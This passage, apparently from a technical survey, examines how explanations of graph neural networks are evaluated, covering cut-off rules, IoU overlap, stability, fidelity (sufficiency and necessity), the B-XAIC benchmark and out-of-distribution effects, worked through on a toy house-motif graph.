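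SubgraphX needs the network's outputs but not its gradients, so it can handle a yes-or-no classifier. Its drawback is the amount of computation it needs. For a five-node candidate in a 25-node graph, the other 20 nodes form more than a million combinations. SubgraphX approximates the Shapley value by considering only nodes within message-passing range of the candidate, but Yuan and colleagues still rate it as needing more computation than the other methods that perturb the input. Proszewska and Siddharth report that even a simpler method, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, took 1.80 seconds to explain a GIN on BA-2motifs, compared with 0.27 for GNNExplainer and 0.06 for Integrated Gradients.

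The extra computation may be worthwhile, because when Longa and colleagues compared twelve explainers on graph classification, SubgraphX did best on average across architectures, both in agreeing with the known answer and in preserving the network's prediction. But SubgraphX returns a connected subgraph, which is poorly suited to BAMultiShapes, where the explanation of a class 1 graph is two motifs that may lie far apart. When they do, SubgraphX must either include the nodes between them or leave one motif out. Ying and colleagues' procedure has a similar problem, because for graph classification they keep only the largest connected piece left after the cut-off.

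### Networks that select before they classify

A self-explainable GNN has a selector $s$ followed by a classifier $c$:

$$G_S = s(G), \qquad \hat{y} = c(G_S)$$

The selector scores the nodes or edges of the input graph $G$ and passes on a subgraph $G_S$, from which the classifier predicts the class $\hat{y}$. Developers usually train both parts together, with a penalty that limits how much of the graph the selector passes on. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) describes one such model that keeps the highest-scoring edges that connect a preset number of nodes. This cut-off is part of the network, so the user doesn't have to choose one afterwards. If the selector passes on a soft mask instead, the classifier still receives information from the whole graph, and the user has to choose a cut-off to get a subgraph.

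These models produce explanations very quickly. In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) measured 0.44 milliseconds per graph on BA-2motifs for GSAT, a self-explainable GNN that learns random attention weights, compared with 61 milliseconds for Integrated Gradients and 291 for GNNExplainer. However, one has to train a new network first, and its explanations don't apply to a GNN already in use. The new network can also be less accurate than an ordinary GNN. On NCI1, a set of molecules screened against lung cancer cells, GSAT reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.78 and an ordinary GIN reached 0.80. The gap was much larger on a node classification task, at 0.43 against 0.69, although Groß and colleagues could not reproduce GSAT's published performance on every dataset.

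The two-part design does not guarantee that the explanation is right, even though the classifier receives only the selected subgraph, because the selector receives the whole graph. If the selector can detect houses, it could pass on a single edge whenever the graph contains a house and a single node otherwise. The classifier would then be accurate, although a lone edge explains nothing about houses. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* that many self-explainable GNNs can reach the best possible accuracy with explanations unrelated to how they infer the label. However, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* that for a restricted but significant family of tasks, the selected subgraphs match prime implicant explanations, which are minimal parts of the input that guarantee the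 prediction.

Groß and colleagues restrict the layers of their own GNNs so that each output is an exact sum of contributions from the nodes. These networks have no selector, and computing the contributions takes 0.62 milliseconds per graph on BA-2motifs. The contributions are again scores. The restriction lowered the F1 score on NCI1 to 0.72.

### From scores to a subgraph

Suppose an explainer gives the nodes of the toy graph the following scores, which add up to one:

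| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The house holds 75% of the total, but node 6 scores slightly higher than node 5, the top of the roof. Three common rules give three different explanations:

| Rule | Nodes kept | Induced subgraph | Idealised classifier's answer |
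|---|---|---|---|
| The five highest scores | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | The square with node 6 attached | No house |
| Every score of at least 0.15 | 1, 2, 3 | The path 1-2-3 | No house |
| The highest scores that together reach 80% | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | The house with node 6 attached | House |

None of the rules suits every graph. Keeping a fixed number of nodes is wrong whenever explanations differ in size, as they do between graphs with one house and graphs with two. A fixed score threshold becomes stricter as graphs grow, because the average score falls from 0.10 with ten nodes to 0.04 with 25. Keeping nodes up to a cumulative share of the total score retains most of the graph when the scores are nearly equal.

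Converting between edge scores and node scores can also change the result. The Integrated Gradients scores from earlier do not separate the six edges of the house from the rest, because edge 3-6 ties with four of them. Ying and colleagues keep all tied edges, which would add 3-6 to the explanation. Longa and colleagues give each node the average score of its edges. Nodes 1 to 5 then score highest, so keeping the top five nodes returns exactly the house.

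After applying the cut-off, one still has to decide whether to keep nodes that have lost all their edges. In the stripped-down GIN, removing only the tail's edges gives an output of 64, while removing its nodes as well gives 59.

### Choosing the cut-off

The cut-off often depends on the known answer. For their synthetic datasets, Ying and colleagues made the explanation the same size as the true motif, and for real data they set the size to ten. They computed accuracy from the scores before any cut-off, so knowing the motif's size mainly makes the drawn subgraphs look better. Groß and colleagues also keep as many nodes as the true explanation contains. Matching the true size makes explainers easy to compare, but a user with a new molecule doesn't know how many atoms to keep.

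Proszewska and Siddharth choose the cut-off that gives the best results on the measures they later report. They discard the lowest-scoring nodes that together hold a share $p$ of the total score, and for each experiment try nine values of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9. If the dataset has a known answer, they keep the value with the highest overlap, which is the number of nodes in both the explanation and the answer divided by the number in either. Otherwise they keep the value with the highest sum of sufficiency and necessity.

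With the scores in the example, the nine values of $p$ give overlaps between 0.20 and 0.83, with an average of 0.56. The reported result would be 0.83, for the house with node 6 attached. Choosing one value of $p$ for a whole experiment inflates the score less than choosing one for each graph, but the result is still the best of nine attempts. Choosing $p$ by overlap can also favour useless explanations. In a graph of 25 nodes with a five-node motif, five randomly chosen nodes have an average overlap of about 0.12, while the entire graph has an overlap of 0.20, so a random explainer would score higher by marking nearly every node. Proszewska and Siddharth treat all models in the same way and analyse how much $p$ matters, so the problem affects the level of the scores more clearly than the ranking of the models.

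One way to avoid choosing a single cut-off is to average over many, as Longa and colleagues do with 99 when they measure how far the prediction changes. Another is to score the ranking itself. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), a benchmark for GNN explanations, does this with average precision or AUROC when the explanation is a specific part of the graph. For nodes, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen node from the true explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it. When the whole graph matters equally, the benchmark instead checks that no part stands out.

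But a good ranking doesn't guarantee a good subgraph. The example scores have an AUROC of 0.96, since only one of the 25 pairs is in the wrong order, yet no cut-off selects exactly the house. Groß and colleagues' results on BA-2motifs show a similar gap. Integrated Gradients had a higher AUROC than GNNExplainer (0.89 against 0.82), but when they kept five nodes, the overlaps were 0.54 and 0.57, and that difference is well within the variation between runs. Choosing the cut-off on one set of graphs and reporting the overlap on another avoids the circularity and still tests the kind of subgraph a user will see.

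## Measuring overlap with a known answer and between repeated runs

Once a cut-off has turned the scores into a subgraph, the simplest test is to compare its nodes with those of another subgraph, which can be the known answer, the explanation of a slightly altered graph, or the explanation from a second run. These comparisons are easy to compute, but they don't measure whether either subgraph agrees with the network.

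### Intersection over union

Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap that already came up in choosing the cut-off. For two subgraphs $G_1$ and $G_2$ with node sets $V_1$ and $V_2$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{IoU}(G_1, G_2) = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

Suppose an explainer marks nodes 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 of the toy graph, while the correct explanation is the house (nodes 1 to 5). Both subgraphs contain nodes 1, 2, 3 and 5, and six nodes appear in at least one of them, so the IoU is 4/6, or 0.67. The IoU ranges from 0, when the subgraphs share no nodes, to 1, when they are identical.

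IoU falls quickly as the number of wrong nodes rises. If both subgraphs have five nodes, one wrong node gives an IoU of 0.67, two give 0.43 and three give 0.25. The best average that Proszewska and Siddharth report on BA-2motifs is about 0.5, which is what explanations of the right size would score with one or two wrong nodes out of five.

Because IoU counts only nodes, the five-node ring that lacks edge 1-2 scores a perfect 1 against the house. Counting edges can give a different result. The subgraph induced by nodes 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 has five edges, four of which are among the house's six, so its edge IoU is 4/7, or 0.57.

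IoU also treats all wrong nodes alike. The explanation with node 6 in place of node 4 scores 0.67, but the idealised classifier predicts "no house" when given only that subgraph. The whole toy graph scores only 0.50, yet the classifier predicts "house" for it.

Whether an IoU score is good depends on the size of the known answer, because marking every node gives an IoU equal to the answer's share of the graph. In *B-XAIC Dataset*, a benchmark of real molecules, the relevant atoms make up on average about 4% of a molecule in the boron-detection task and about 64% in the ring-counting task, so marking every atom would give average IoUs of about 0.04 and 0.64. A score of 0.6 would therefore be impressive for boron detection, but in ring counting it would be lower than the average score from marking every atom.

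### Four comparisons

Proszewska and Siddharth use IoU in six tests. Two check whether instance-level and model-level explanations agree. The other four, in the table below, evaluate only instance-level explanations. In the formulas, $h(G)$ is the subgraph that the explainer returns for the graph $G$, $f(G)$ is the class that the network predicts, $E$ is the known answer, and $S$ is an altered copy of $G$.

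| Test | What one compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| A1, accuracy | The explanation and the known answer | $\mathrm{IoU}(h(G), E)$ |
| I3, robustness to node changes | The explanations before and after some nodes get new features | $\mathrm{IoU}(h(S), h(G))$ with $S \sim P_X(G, \delta)$ and $f(S) = f(G)$ |
| I4, robustness to edge changes | The explanations before and after some edges appear or disappear | $\mathrm{IoU}(h(S), h(G))$ with $S \sim P_A(G, \delta^-, \delta^+)$ and $f(S) = f(G)$ |
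| I5, consistency | Two explanations of the same graph | $\mathrm{IoU}(h_1, h_2)$ with $h_1, h_2 \sim h(G)$ |

The procedure $P_X$ gives each node, with probability $\delta$, a feature drawn at random from the dataset. The procedure $P_A$ removes edges with probability $\delta^-$ and adds them with probability $\delta^+$.

I3 and I4 count only the altered graphs for which the network predicts the same class as before. If we remove edge 8-9 from the toy graph, the idealised classifier still predicts "house", and a good explainer should mark the same five nodes. If we remove edge 1-2, the prediction changes to "no house". The old explanation is then wrong, so requiring the same subgraph would penalise a correct explainer.

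But a changed graph can keep its class for a different reason. In a graph with two houses, breaking one of them leaves the answer at "house". An explainer that correctly marked both houses before and the surviving one afterwards would have an IoU of only 0.5. Proszewska and Siddharth avoid this case by altering only the part of the graph outside the explanation. They give each node outside it a new feature with probability 0.1 and remove each edge outside it with the same probability. They add edges with a probability of 0.1 times the average density of the dataset's graphs. For a typical BA-2motifs graph whose explanation is the motif, this removes about two edges and adds about two.

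Protecting the explanation from alterations has a drawback when the explanation is wrong. Suppose an explainer marks nodes 6 to 10, the tail of the toy graph. The alterations can now change the house, but if they break it, the prediction changes and the test excludes that graph. The wrong explanation is therefore tested only on graphs where the alterations happened not to break the house, which is the part that matters.

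I3 is also less useful on graphs without informative features. If every node in the dataset has the same feature, drawing a new one at random changes nothing, so I3 only compares two runs on the same graph. I3 is therefore the same measure as I5 for models that run on BA-2motifs without node features.

I5 results depend on what varies between runs. Di Mauro and colleagues found that restarts of GNNExplainer often disagree, whereas Integrated Gradients has no random step, so two runs on the same network always have an IoU of 1. Proszewska and Siddharth's formula compares two explanations of one network, but they also describe consistency as stability across different models. A retrained network may use different parts of the graph, so its explanation can differ from the original network's even when both are correct.

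Two runs on a single network can also differ without either being wrong. If a graph contains two houses and an explainer marks one of them at random, half the pairs of runs will have an IoU of 0, even though either house is enough for the classifier to predict "house". An explainer with no random step would always mark the same house, so its runs would have an IoU of 1 with each other, but they would not reveal the second house.

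Larger explanations overlap more by chance. Two random sets of five nodes from the toy graph have an average IoU of 0.35, while two random sets of nine have an average of 0.82. Stability scores are therefore comparable only between explanations of similar size.

### When the network does not use the known answer

A low A1 score doesn't always mean the explainer is wrong, because the network may need only part of the motif. Suppose a network classifies a graph as "house" whenever it contains a triangle. On the toy graph, its output depends only on nodes 1, 2 and 5. An explainer that marks exactly these three nodes is correct, yet its A1 score is 3/5, or 0.60, lower than the 0.67 for the subgraph with the stray node 6. An explainer that marks the whole house scores 1, although two of the five nodes don't affect the output.

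Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) devoted a paper to this problem, *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, and later researchers have drawn different lessons from it. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) avoid known answers altogether in *Measuring What Matters*. They argue that an explanation has to reflect the network, which may have learned different patterns from the ones people defined. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite Faber and colleagues for a more limited conclusion, that a score against a known answer is only as good as that answer. They still use such a score as their main measure of quality, because they consider the known answers in their four datasets reliable. Their evidence is a check in an earlier paper that shares three authors with theirs.

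Both positions are defensible, but they lead to different uses of A1. A1 measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people expect. It is evidence of faithfulness only if there is a separate reason to think the network uses the known answer. On BA-2motifs, high accuracy is a weak reason to think so, because a network can score well without recognising houses.

### B-XAIC and labels computed from the molecule

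*B-XAIC Dataset* takes 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and defines seven yes-or-no tasks. The tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus, any halogen, an indole (a particular pair of fused rings), any of a list of structures known to cause false positives in drug screening, more than four rings, and a ring with more than six atoms. A program can compute each label from the molecule's structure, so, unlike with MUTAG, there is no doubt about what determines the label.

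The benchmark's main comparison of explainers uses only GIN, the most accurate of the networks tested, which excludes cases where a network plainly failed to learn the task. GIN's F1 score was above 99.9% for boron, phosphorus and halogens, and 98.3% for indoles, where GCN reached 88.3% and GAT 67.3%. But GIN scored only about 93% on the screening structures and on large rings.

The other novelty concerns molecules in which no part matters more than another. These make up about 98% of the boron task, and IoU is of no use for them because the known answer is empty. B-XAIC's check that no part stands out gives an explanation a score of 1 if none of its atoms has an unusually high or low importance, and 0 otherwise. The remaining molecules get an AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance. These are the average scores for GIN over all tasks:

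| Explainer (scores for atoms) | Nothing relevant | Relevant part present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Guided Backpropagation (a variant of gradients) | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The methods that find the relevant atoms also tend to single out atoms when none are relevant. GNNExplainer tends not to, but its score of 0.54 on molecules that do have relevant atoms is barely better than chance. The two columns should be read separately because their average is misleading. A useless explainer that gave every atom the same score would get 1 on molecules with no relevant atoms and 0.5 on the rest. Its average of 0.75 would be higher than that of any explainer in the comparison.

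Computed labels also don't guarantee that a network uses the marked atoms. The explainers did worst on the ring tasks. Rings may be hard to explain, but the networks may also have solved these tasks without recognising them. The number of rings in a connected molecule equals the number of bonds minus the number of atoms plus one, so a network could detect "more than four rings" by counting atoms and bonds. GIN, which sums the vectors of each atom's neighbours and can count easily, scored 99.6% on this task, against 87.3% for GCN and 82.9% for GAT. These scores are consistent with counting but don't prove it. If GIN does count, every atom and bond matters to its answer, and the explainers' low scores on this task are partly due to the benchmark's labels. The boron task is much safer, because it would be hard for a network to detect boron almost without error from anything but the boron atoms.

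### Explaining an explanation

Self-explainable GNNs allow another test of stability. Since the selector takes a graph and returns a subgraph, one can give it its own output and see whether it selects the same subgraph again. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, write this condition, self-consistency, as

$$h(G) = h(h(G))$$

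and found that self-explainable GNNs often violate it. They present self-consistency as a consequence of faithfulness, by which they mean that the network makes the same prediction on the explanation as on the whole graph. That doesn't follow in general. If a selector marks nodes 1 to 6 of the toy graph and then, given only those six nodes, marks nodes 1 to 5, the idealised classifier answers "house" every time, but the two explanations differ.

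The later study by Tai and colleagues investigates why the explanations change. It uses four types of self-explainable GNN, including GAT, GSAT and SMGNN, which penalises the size of the explanation, with ten trained networks of each type for each of four datasets: BA-2motifs and three sets of molecules. Each network first gives every edge a score $m^{(1)}$ between 0 and 1. The researchers then weight the edges by these scores and run the network again to get a second score $m^{(2)}$ for every edge. On BA-2motifs, the edges of the true motif kept nearly the same scores, and the changes were mostly confined to some of the edges outside it.

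Message passing accounts for the changes. The selector scores an edge from the vectors of the two nodes it joins, and those vectors depend on the surrounding edges, whose weights have now changed. The stripped-down GIN shows the effect if we keep nodes 1 to 6 of the toy graph and delete the rest:

| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value after two layers, whole graph | 14 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
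| Value after two layers, nodes 1 to 6 only | 14 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 6 |

Four of the house's nodes keep their values and node 3's changes slightly, but node 6 loses 40% of its value. A selector that scores edges from these values would leave the scores of most of the house's edges unchanged, but could give edge 3-6 a very different score.

This doesn't explain why only some of the edges outside the motif change. Tai and colleagues suggest that training gives some edges a fixed positive or negative signal, while the scores of the remaining edges follow those of their neighbours. To test this, they measured whether an edge's score changed more when its neighbours' scores did, using SMGNN on BA-2motifs. With a weak size penalty, the link was stronger for unimportant edges than for important ones. With the strongest penalty, it could be stronger for important edges, and the network's accuracy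 fell from at least 95% to 81%. The results fit the hypothesis, but Tai and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the signals indirectly and have not proved the cause.

If unstable edges are mostly wrong ones, instability can be used to correct the scores. Tai and colleagues reduce each edge's score in proportion to its change:

$$\tilde m = \max\left(0,\ \left(1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|\right) m^{(1)}\right)$$

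where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that scores 0.8 and then 0.4 drops to 0.48, below an edge that scores 0.7 both times. The correction raised the AUROC against the known answer in all 16 combinations of network type and dataset. Most gains were small, partly because many scores were already above 96%. The largest was for GAT on a dataset where the task is to detect benzene rings, from 83.5% to 87.4%. So instability does carry some information about errors, but many wrong edges are stable and survive the correction.

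Retraining the network is a more demanding test. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that networks of the same type gave inconsistent explanations when they differed only in their random seeds. They attribute this to redundancy. When the penalty on explanation size is weak, the selector can add irrelevant edges, and different networks add different ones. Averaging the explanations of several networks reduces the problem, but with five networks it adds about 400% to the computation, compared with 4–6% for the correction based on a second pass. Combining the two methods works better than averaging alone, so each seems to correct errors that the other misses.

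### Stable explanations can be wrong

An explainer that always returns the same nodes is perfectly stable, even if it ignores the network. One that always marks the five highest-numbered nodes marks the tail of the toy graph, and scores 1 on I3, I4 and I5 but 0 on A1. One that always marks the five lowest-numbered nodes returns exactly the house and gets a perfect score on all four tests, but only because we numbered the house first. Renumbering the nodes would reveal this, so it is a sensible check on any dataset whose makers attach the motif in a fixed position.

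Training for stability can produce a similar failure. When Tai and colleagues fine-tuned GAT to repeat its own explanations on Mutagenicity, the average edge score rose from 89% to 99.99% of the maximum. An explanation that contains the whole graph is trivially self-consistent, because feeding it back gives the network the same input. The network's accuracy stayed at about 93%, but the AUROC of its explanations against the known answer fell from 91.7% to 81.8%. Adding a penalty on explanation size lowered the average edge score to about 10% and raised the AUROC to 98.3%.

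Nerini and colleagues' benchmark shows on a larger scale how little stability reveals. They ran eight explainers on GCNs and GATs across ten tasks, all of which involve predictions about single nodes or edges rather than whole graphs, and generated about two million explanations. For the stability of edge scores, they run an explainer twice on the same input, scale each list of scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ to length one, and compute

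$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{s_1}{\lVert s_1\rVert} - \frac{s_2}{\lVert s_2\rVert} \right\rVert$$

They average this over many pairs of runs. Six of the eight explainers have no random step and scored 1.00 throughout. To measure faithfulness without a known answer, they also computed pertinence, the share of steps at which removing or replacing the highest-scoring parts lowers the network's output faster than doing so in random order. A random ranking should score about 0.5, or somewhat less, because ties count as failures. These are the results for node classification, where the stability and pertinence are those of the scores for node features:

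| Explainer | Stability | Pertinence |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Deconvolution (another variant of gradients) | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| GraphMask (learns which messages to drop) | 0.96 | 0.52 |

Saliency is more stable than GNNExplainer but much less faithful by this measure. On edge classification, its stability was 1.00, but its pertinence for features was only 0.51, about what a random ranking would get. Nerini and colleagues conclude that their stability score is mainly useful in practice for identifying explainers that need several runs.

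Even for that purpose, the formula can make an explainer look more stable than it is. Suppose one run gives each of the six house edges a score of 0.52 and each of the five tail edges 0.48, and a second run swaps the two scores. The rankings are opposite, but the stability is 0.96 because the scores are so close. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first run would return nodes 1 to 5 and the second would return node 3 and nodes 6 to 10, an IoU of 0.10. This might help explain why GNNExplainer scored between 0.96 and 0.99 for edges in this benchmark, while Di Mauro and colleagues found its rankings only weakly correlated between restarts, although the two studies also used different tasks. I5 is more relevant for someone who will be shown a subgraph.

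### Trading stability against fidelity

*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) tested whether stable explanations are usually faithful, in which case it would matter little which property an explainer optimised. Its search method lets the user set separate weights for fidelity, interpretability and stability. Fidelity combines the network's response to the explanation alone with its response to the graph without it. Interpretability is the presence of familiar motifs associated with the class. Stability is how consistent the explanation remains when the input graph changes slightly. The study varied the weights on MUTAG and BA-2motifs and recorded how all three properties changed.

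On MUTAG, fidelity and stability rose and fell together. The balance between the weights for fidelity and interpretability explained 68% to 95% of the variation in the results, and adding the stability weight explained at most another 6 percentage points. The stability weight mattered more on BA-2motifs, where adding it raised the explained variation in fidelity from 26% to 46% under one measure of graph similarity and from 34% to 44% under the other.

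The agreement on MUTAG is weaker evidence than it seems, because Verma and colleagues' stability score includes the other two properties. For each altered graph, they multiply the similarity between the old and new explanations by a reward that consists of the new explanation's weighted fidelity and interpretability, then add up the products. A graph with a similarity of 0.8 would contribute 0.72 if the reward were 0.9, but 0.24 if it were 0.3. As Verma and colleagues point out, the formula therefore guarantees some correlation between fidelity and stability. An IoU between the explanations, as in I4, would not have this problem.

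By contrast, interpretability broadly declined on BA-2motifs as Verma and colleagues increased the weight on stability. Interpretability here means containing the planted house or ring, so it is close to a match with the known answer. They attribute the decline to the search returning hybrids that resemble all the explanations for the altered graphs but match the planted motif less well.

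## Testing whether the subgraph is sufficient and necessary

A subgraph can match the known answer and reappear in every run even though the network doesn't use it. To find out whether the network uses it, we have to change the input graph and run the network again, which we can do without a known answer. A sufficiency test keeps the explanation and changes or removes the rest of the graph, and the prediction should stay the same. A necessity test changes or removes the explanation, and the prediction should change.

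### Four ways to run the tests

The tests differ in how much of the graph they take away. For the toy graph, with the house as the explanation, the main variants are:

| Variant | Property tested | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation | Sufficiency | Nodes 1 to 5 |
| Keep the explanation and sample the rest | Sufficiency | Nodes 1 to 5 and a random selection from the tail |
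| Delete the whole explanation | Necessity | The tail |
| Delete random parts of the explanation | Necessity | The tail and a random selection from the house |

The simplest score is the share of graphs that pass. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses the terms probability of sufficiency and probability of necessity for these shares. Most papers instead report two fidelity scores, which Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, write as

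$$\mathrm{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big(\mathbb{1}[f(G_i) = y_i] - \mathbb{1}[f(G_i \setminus h(G_i)) = y_i]\Big)$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big(\mathbb{1}[f(G_i) = y_i] - \mathbb{1}[f(h(G_i)) = y_i]\Big)$$

where $y_i$ is the true label of graph $G_i$, $h(G_i)$ is its explanation, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A high $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ means that the explanations are necessary, and a low $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ means that they are sufficient. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives a version that uses the predicted probability of the label in place of the 0 or 1.

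Using the true label can make $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ too low when the network misclassifies some graphs. Suppose a network with two classes is right on 81% of graphs, as Jeon and Park's GIN was on Mutagenicity, and deleting the explanation always changes the prediction. Each correctly classified graph adds 1 to the sum. Each misclassified graph subtracts 1, because changing a wrong prediction makes it correct when there are only two classes. $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ is then $0.81 - 0.19 = 0.62$, although every explanation was necessary. Comparing with the network's own prediction gives 1, which is the right answer if the aim is to explain the network.

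### Conflicting names

Papers use $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ and $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ in opposite senses. Di Mauro and colleagues follow the usual convention, in which $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ removes the explanation and measures necessity. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, by Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ keeps the explanation and $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ removes it. Proszewska and Siddharth also use "fidelity+" to mean sufficiency. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022), $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scoring parts one at a time, while $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ removes them one at a time.

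The mix-up can reverse a result. A common way to combine the two scores is the characterization score,

$$\frac{2 \times \mathrm{Fid}^+ \times (1 - \mathrm{Fid}^-)}{\mathrm{Fid}^+ + (1 - \mathrm{Fid}^-)}$$

If an explainer's subgraphs preserve the prediction on 90% of graphs when kept alone, and change it on 90% of graphs when deleted, the usual definitions give a $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ of 0.9, a $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ of 0.1 and a combined score of 0.9. With the definitions that Zhang and colleagues print, the first two values swap and the same formula gives a combined score of 0.1. It therefore helps to check what each paper deletes before comparing their numbers. Using the words "sufficiency" and "necessity" instead avoids the problem.

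### I1 and I2 on the toy graph

Proszewska and Siddharth's measures of sufficiency and necessity, I1 and I2, both sample part of the graph:

$$\mathrm{I1} = \mathbb{1}[f(S) = c], \quad h(G) \subset S \subset G$$

$$\mathrm{I2} = \mathbb{1}[f(S) \neq c], \quad S \subset G,\ h(G) \not\subset S$$

Here $c$ is the predicted class and $S$ is a random subgraph. One averages the result over many draws of $S$. For I1, $S$ always contains the whole explanation, and it contains each remaining node with probability 0.5.

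The paper describes I2 in two ways. In the main text's formula, $S$ may contain part of the explanation but not all of it. In the appendix, $S$ excludes every node of the explanation and includes each other node with probability 0.5.

Suppose an explainer marks nodes 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 of the toy graph. The idealised classifier predicts "house" only if the sample also contains node 4, which happens half the time, so I1 is 0.5. Under the appendix's version of I2, the sample never contains nodes 1, 2, 3 and 5, so the prediction always changes and I2 is 1. If the explainer marks exactly the house, both scores are 1.

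The table compares six explanations. For the main-text version of I2, every permitted set of nodes is assumed to be equally likely. The classifier is also assumed to output "no house" for an empty graph.

| Explanation | Keep only | I1 | Delete whole | I2 (appendix) | I2 (main text) | Delete one of its nodes at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The house | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The house and node 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
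| The whole graph | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Nodes 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| The triangle 1-2-5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The tail | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |

I1 halves for each house node missing from the explanation, so it gives partial credit where the keep-only test gives none.

I2 is much less informative here. The tail has an I2 of 0.97, even though it is irrelevant to the answer and deleting all of it changes nothing. The sampling also removes about half of the other nodes, so all five house nodes remain in only one draw in 32. The answer changes because the sampling breaks the house, whichever explanation is being tested.

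### Surplus nodes and the case for measuring size

I1 and the appendix's version of I2 do not penalise surplus nodes. Both give perfect scores to the house with node 6 attached and to the entire graph. The main-text version of I2 does penalise surplus nodes, but for a five-node motif and this classifier the penalty is at most 1/32 (about 0.03). Deleting one random node of the explanation tests for surplus far better. Node 6 lowers that score to 0.83, because one deletion in six removes a node that doesn't matter.

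This bears on Proszewska and Siddharth's decision to leave sparsity, the usual measure of how small an explanation is, out of their framework. They are right that sparsity is a poor score on its own, since it would rank the triangle above the house. But the triangle already does badly on I1, so measuring size separately would not hide what the triangle omits. They say I2 is meant to ensure that an explanation includes only the most critical features, but it does not do this on the toy graph. The overlap score A1 detects surplus nodes if the dataset has a known answer, but otherwise nothing in the instance-level part of the framework does so directly.

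The gap also affects the choice of the cut-off $p$ when there is no known answer, because that choice then depends on the sum of I1 and I2. With the example scores from the discussion of cut-offs, $p = 0.1$ keeps nodes 1 to 7 and $p = 0.2$ keeps nodes 1 to 6. Under the appendix's definition, both reach the maximum sum of 2, so the sum gives no reason to prefer the smaller subgraph.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) requires an explanation to be almost sufficient and small compared with the input graph. The simplest way to apply this is to report the number of nodes next to the two scores and use it only to choose between explanations that do equally well on both.

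Necessity can also be impossible to satisfy. When the idealised classifier outputs "no house", every subgraph of the input also lacks a house. All explanations of that output are therefore sufficient and none is necessary, so we cannot use these tests to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

### Graphs unlike the training data

The idealised classifier gives a meaningful answer for any fragment of a graph, but a trained network may not, because it has learned only from whole graphs. A graph unlike those in the training data is out-of-distribution, and the network's output on it is unreliable.

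BA-2motifs shows how much this can distort the tests. The random part of a typical graph has 20 nodes and 19 edges, and one more edge joins it to the motif. Graphs with a house therefore have 26 edges and graphs with a ring have 25. After one layer, the stripped-down GIN gives sums of 77 and 75, so a network that predicts "house" whenever the sum exceeds 76 would classify every such graph correctly. But given only a house, it computes a sum of 17 and predicts "ring", as it does for any smaller piece of any graph in the dataset. Every explanation of a "ring" prediction then passes the sufficiency test and fails the necessity test. For a "house" prediction, every explanation short of the whole graph fails the sufficiency test and passes the necessity test. The scores therefore depend on the predicted class and don't measure the quality of the explanation.

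Real molecules raise the same difficulty. As Zheng and colleagues point out, the NO₂ group in MUTAG has only two edges, while the molecules the network learned from are much larger. A test that keeps only the explanation assumes that the network can classify such a small fragment correctly. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) looked at the pooled vectors that a trained GIN computes for MUTAG. The vectors for explanations of toxic molecules lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and the GIN misclassified these valid toxic fragments as non-toxic.

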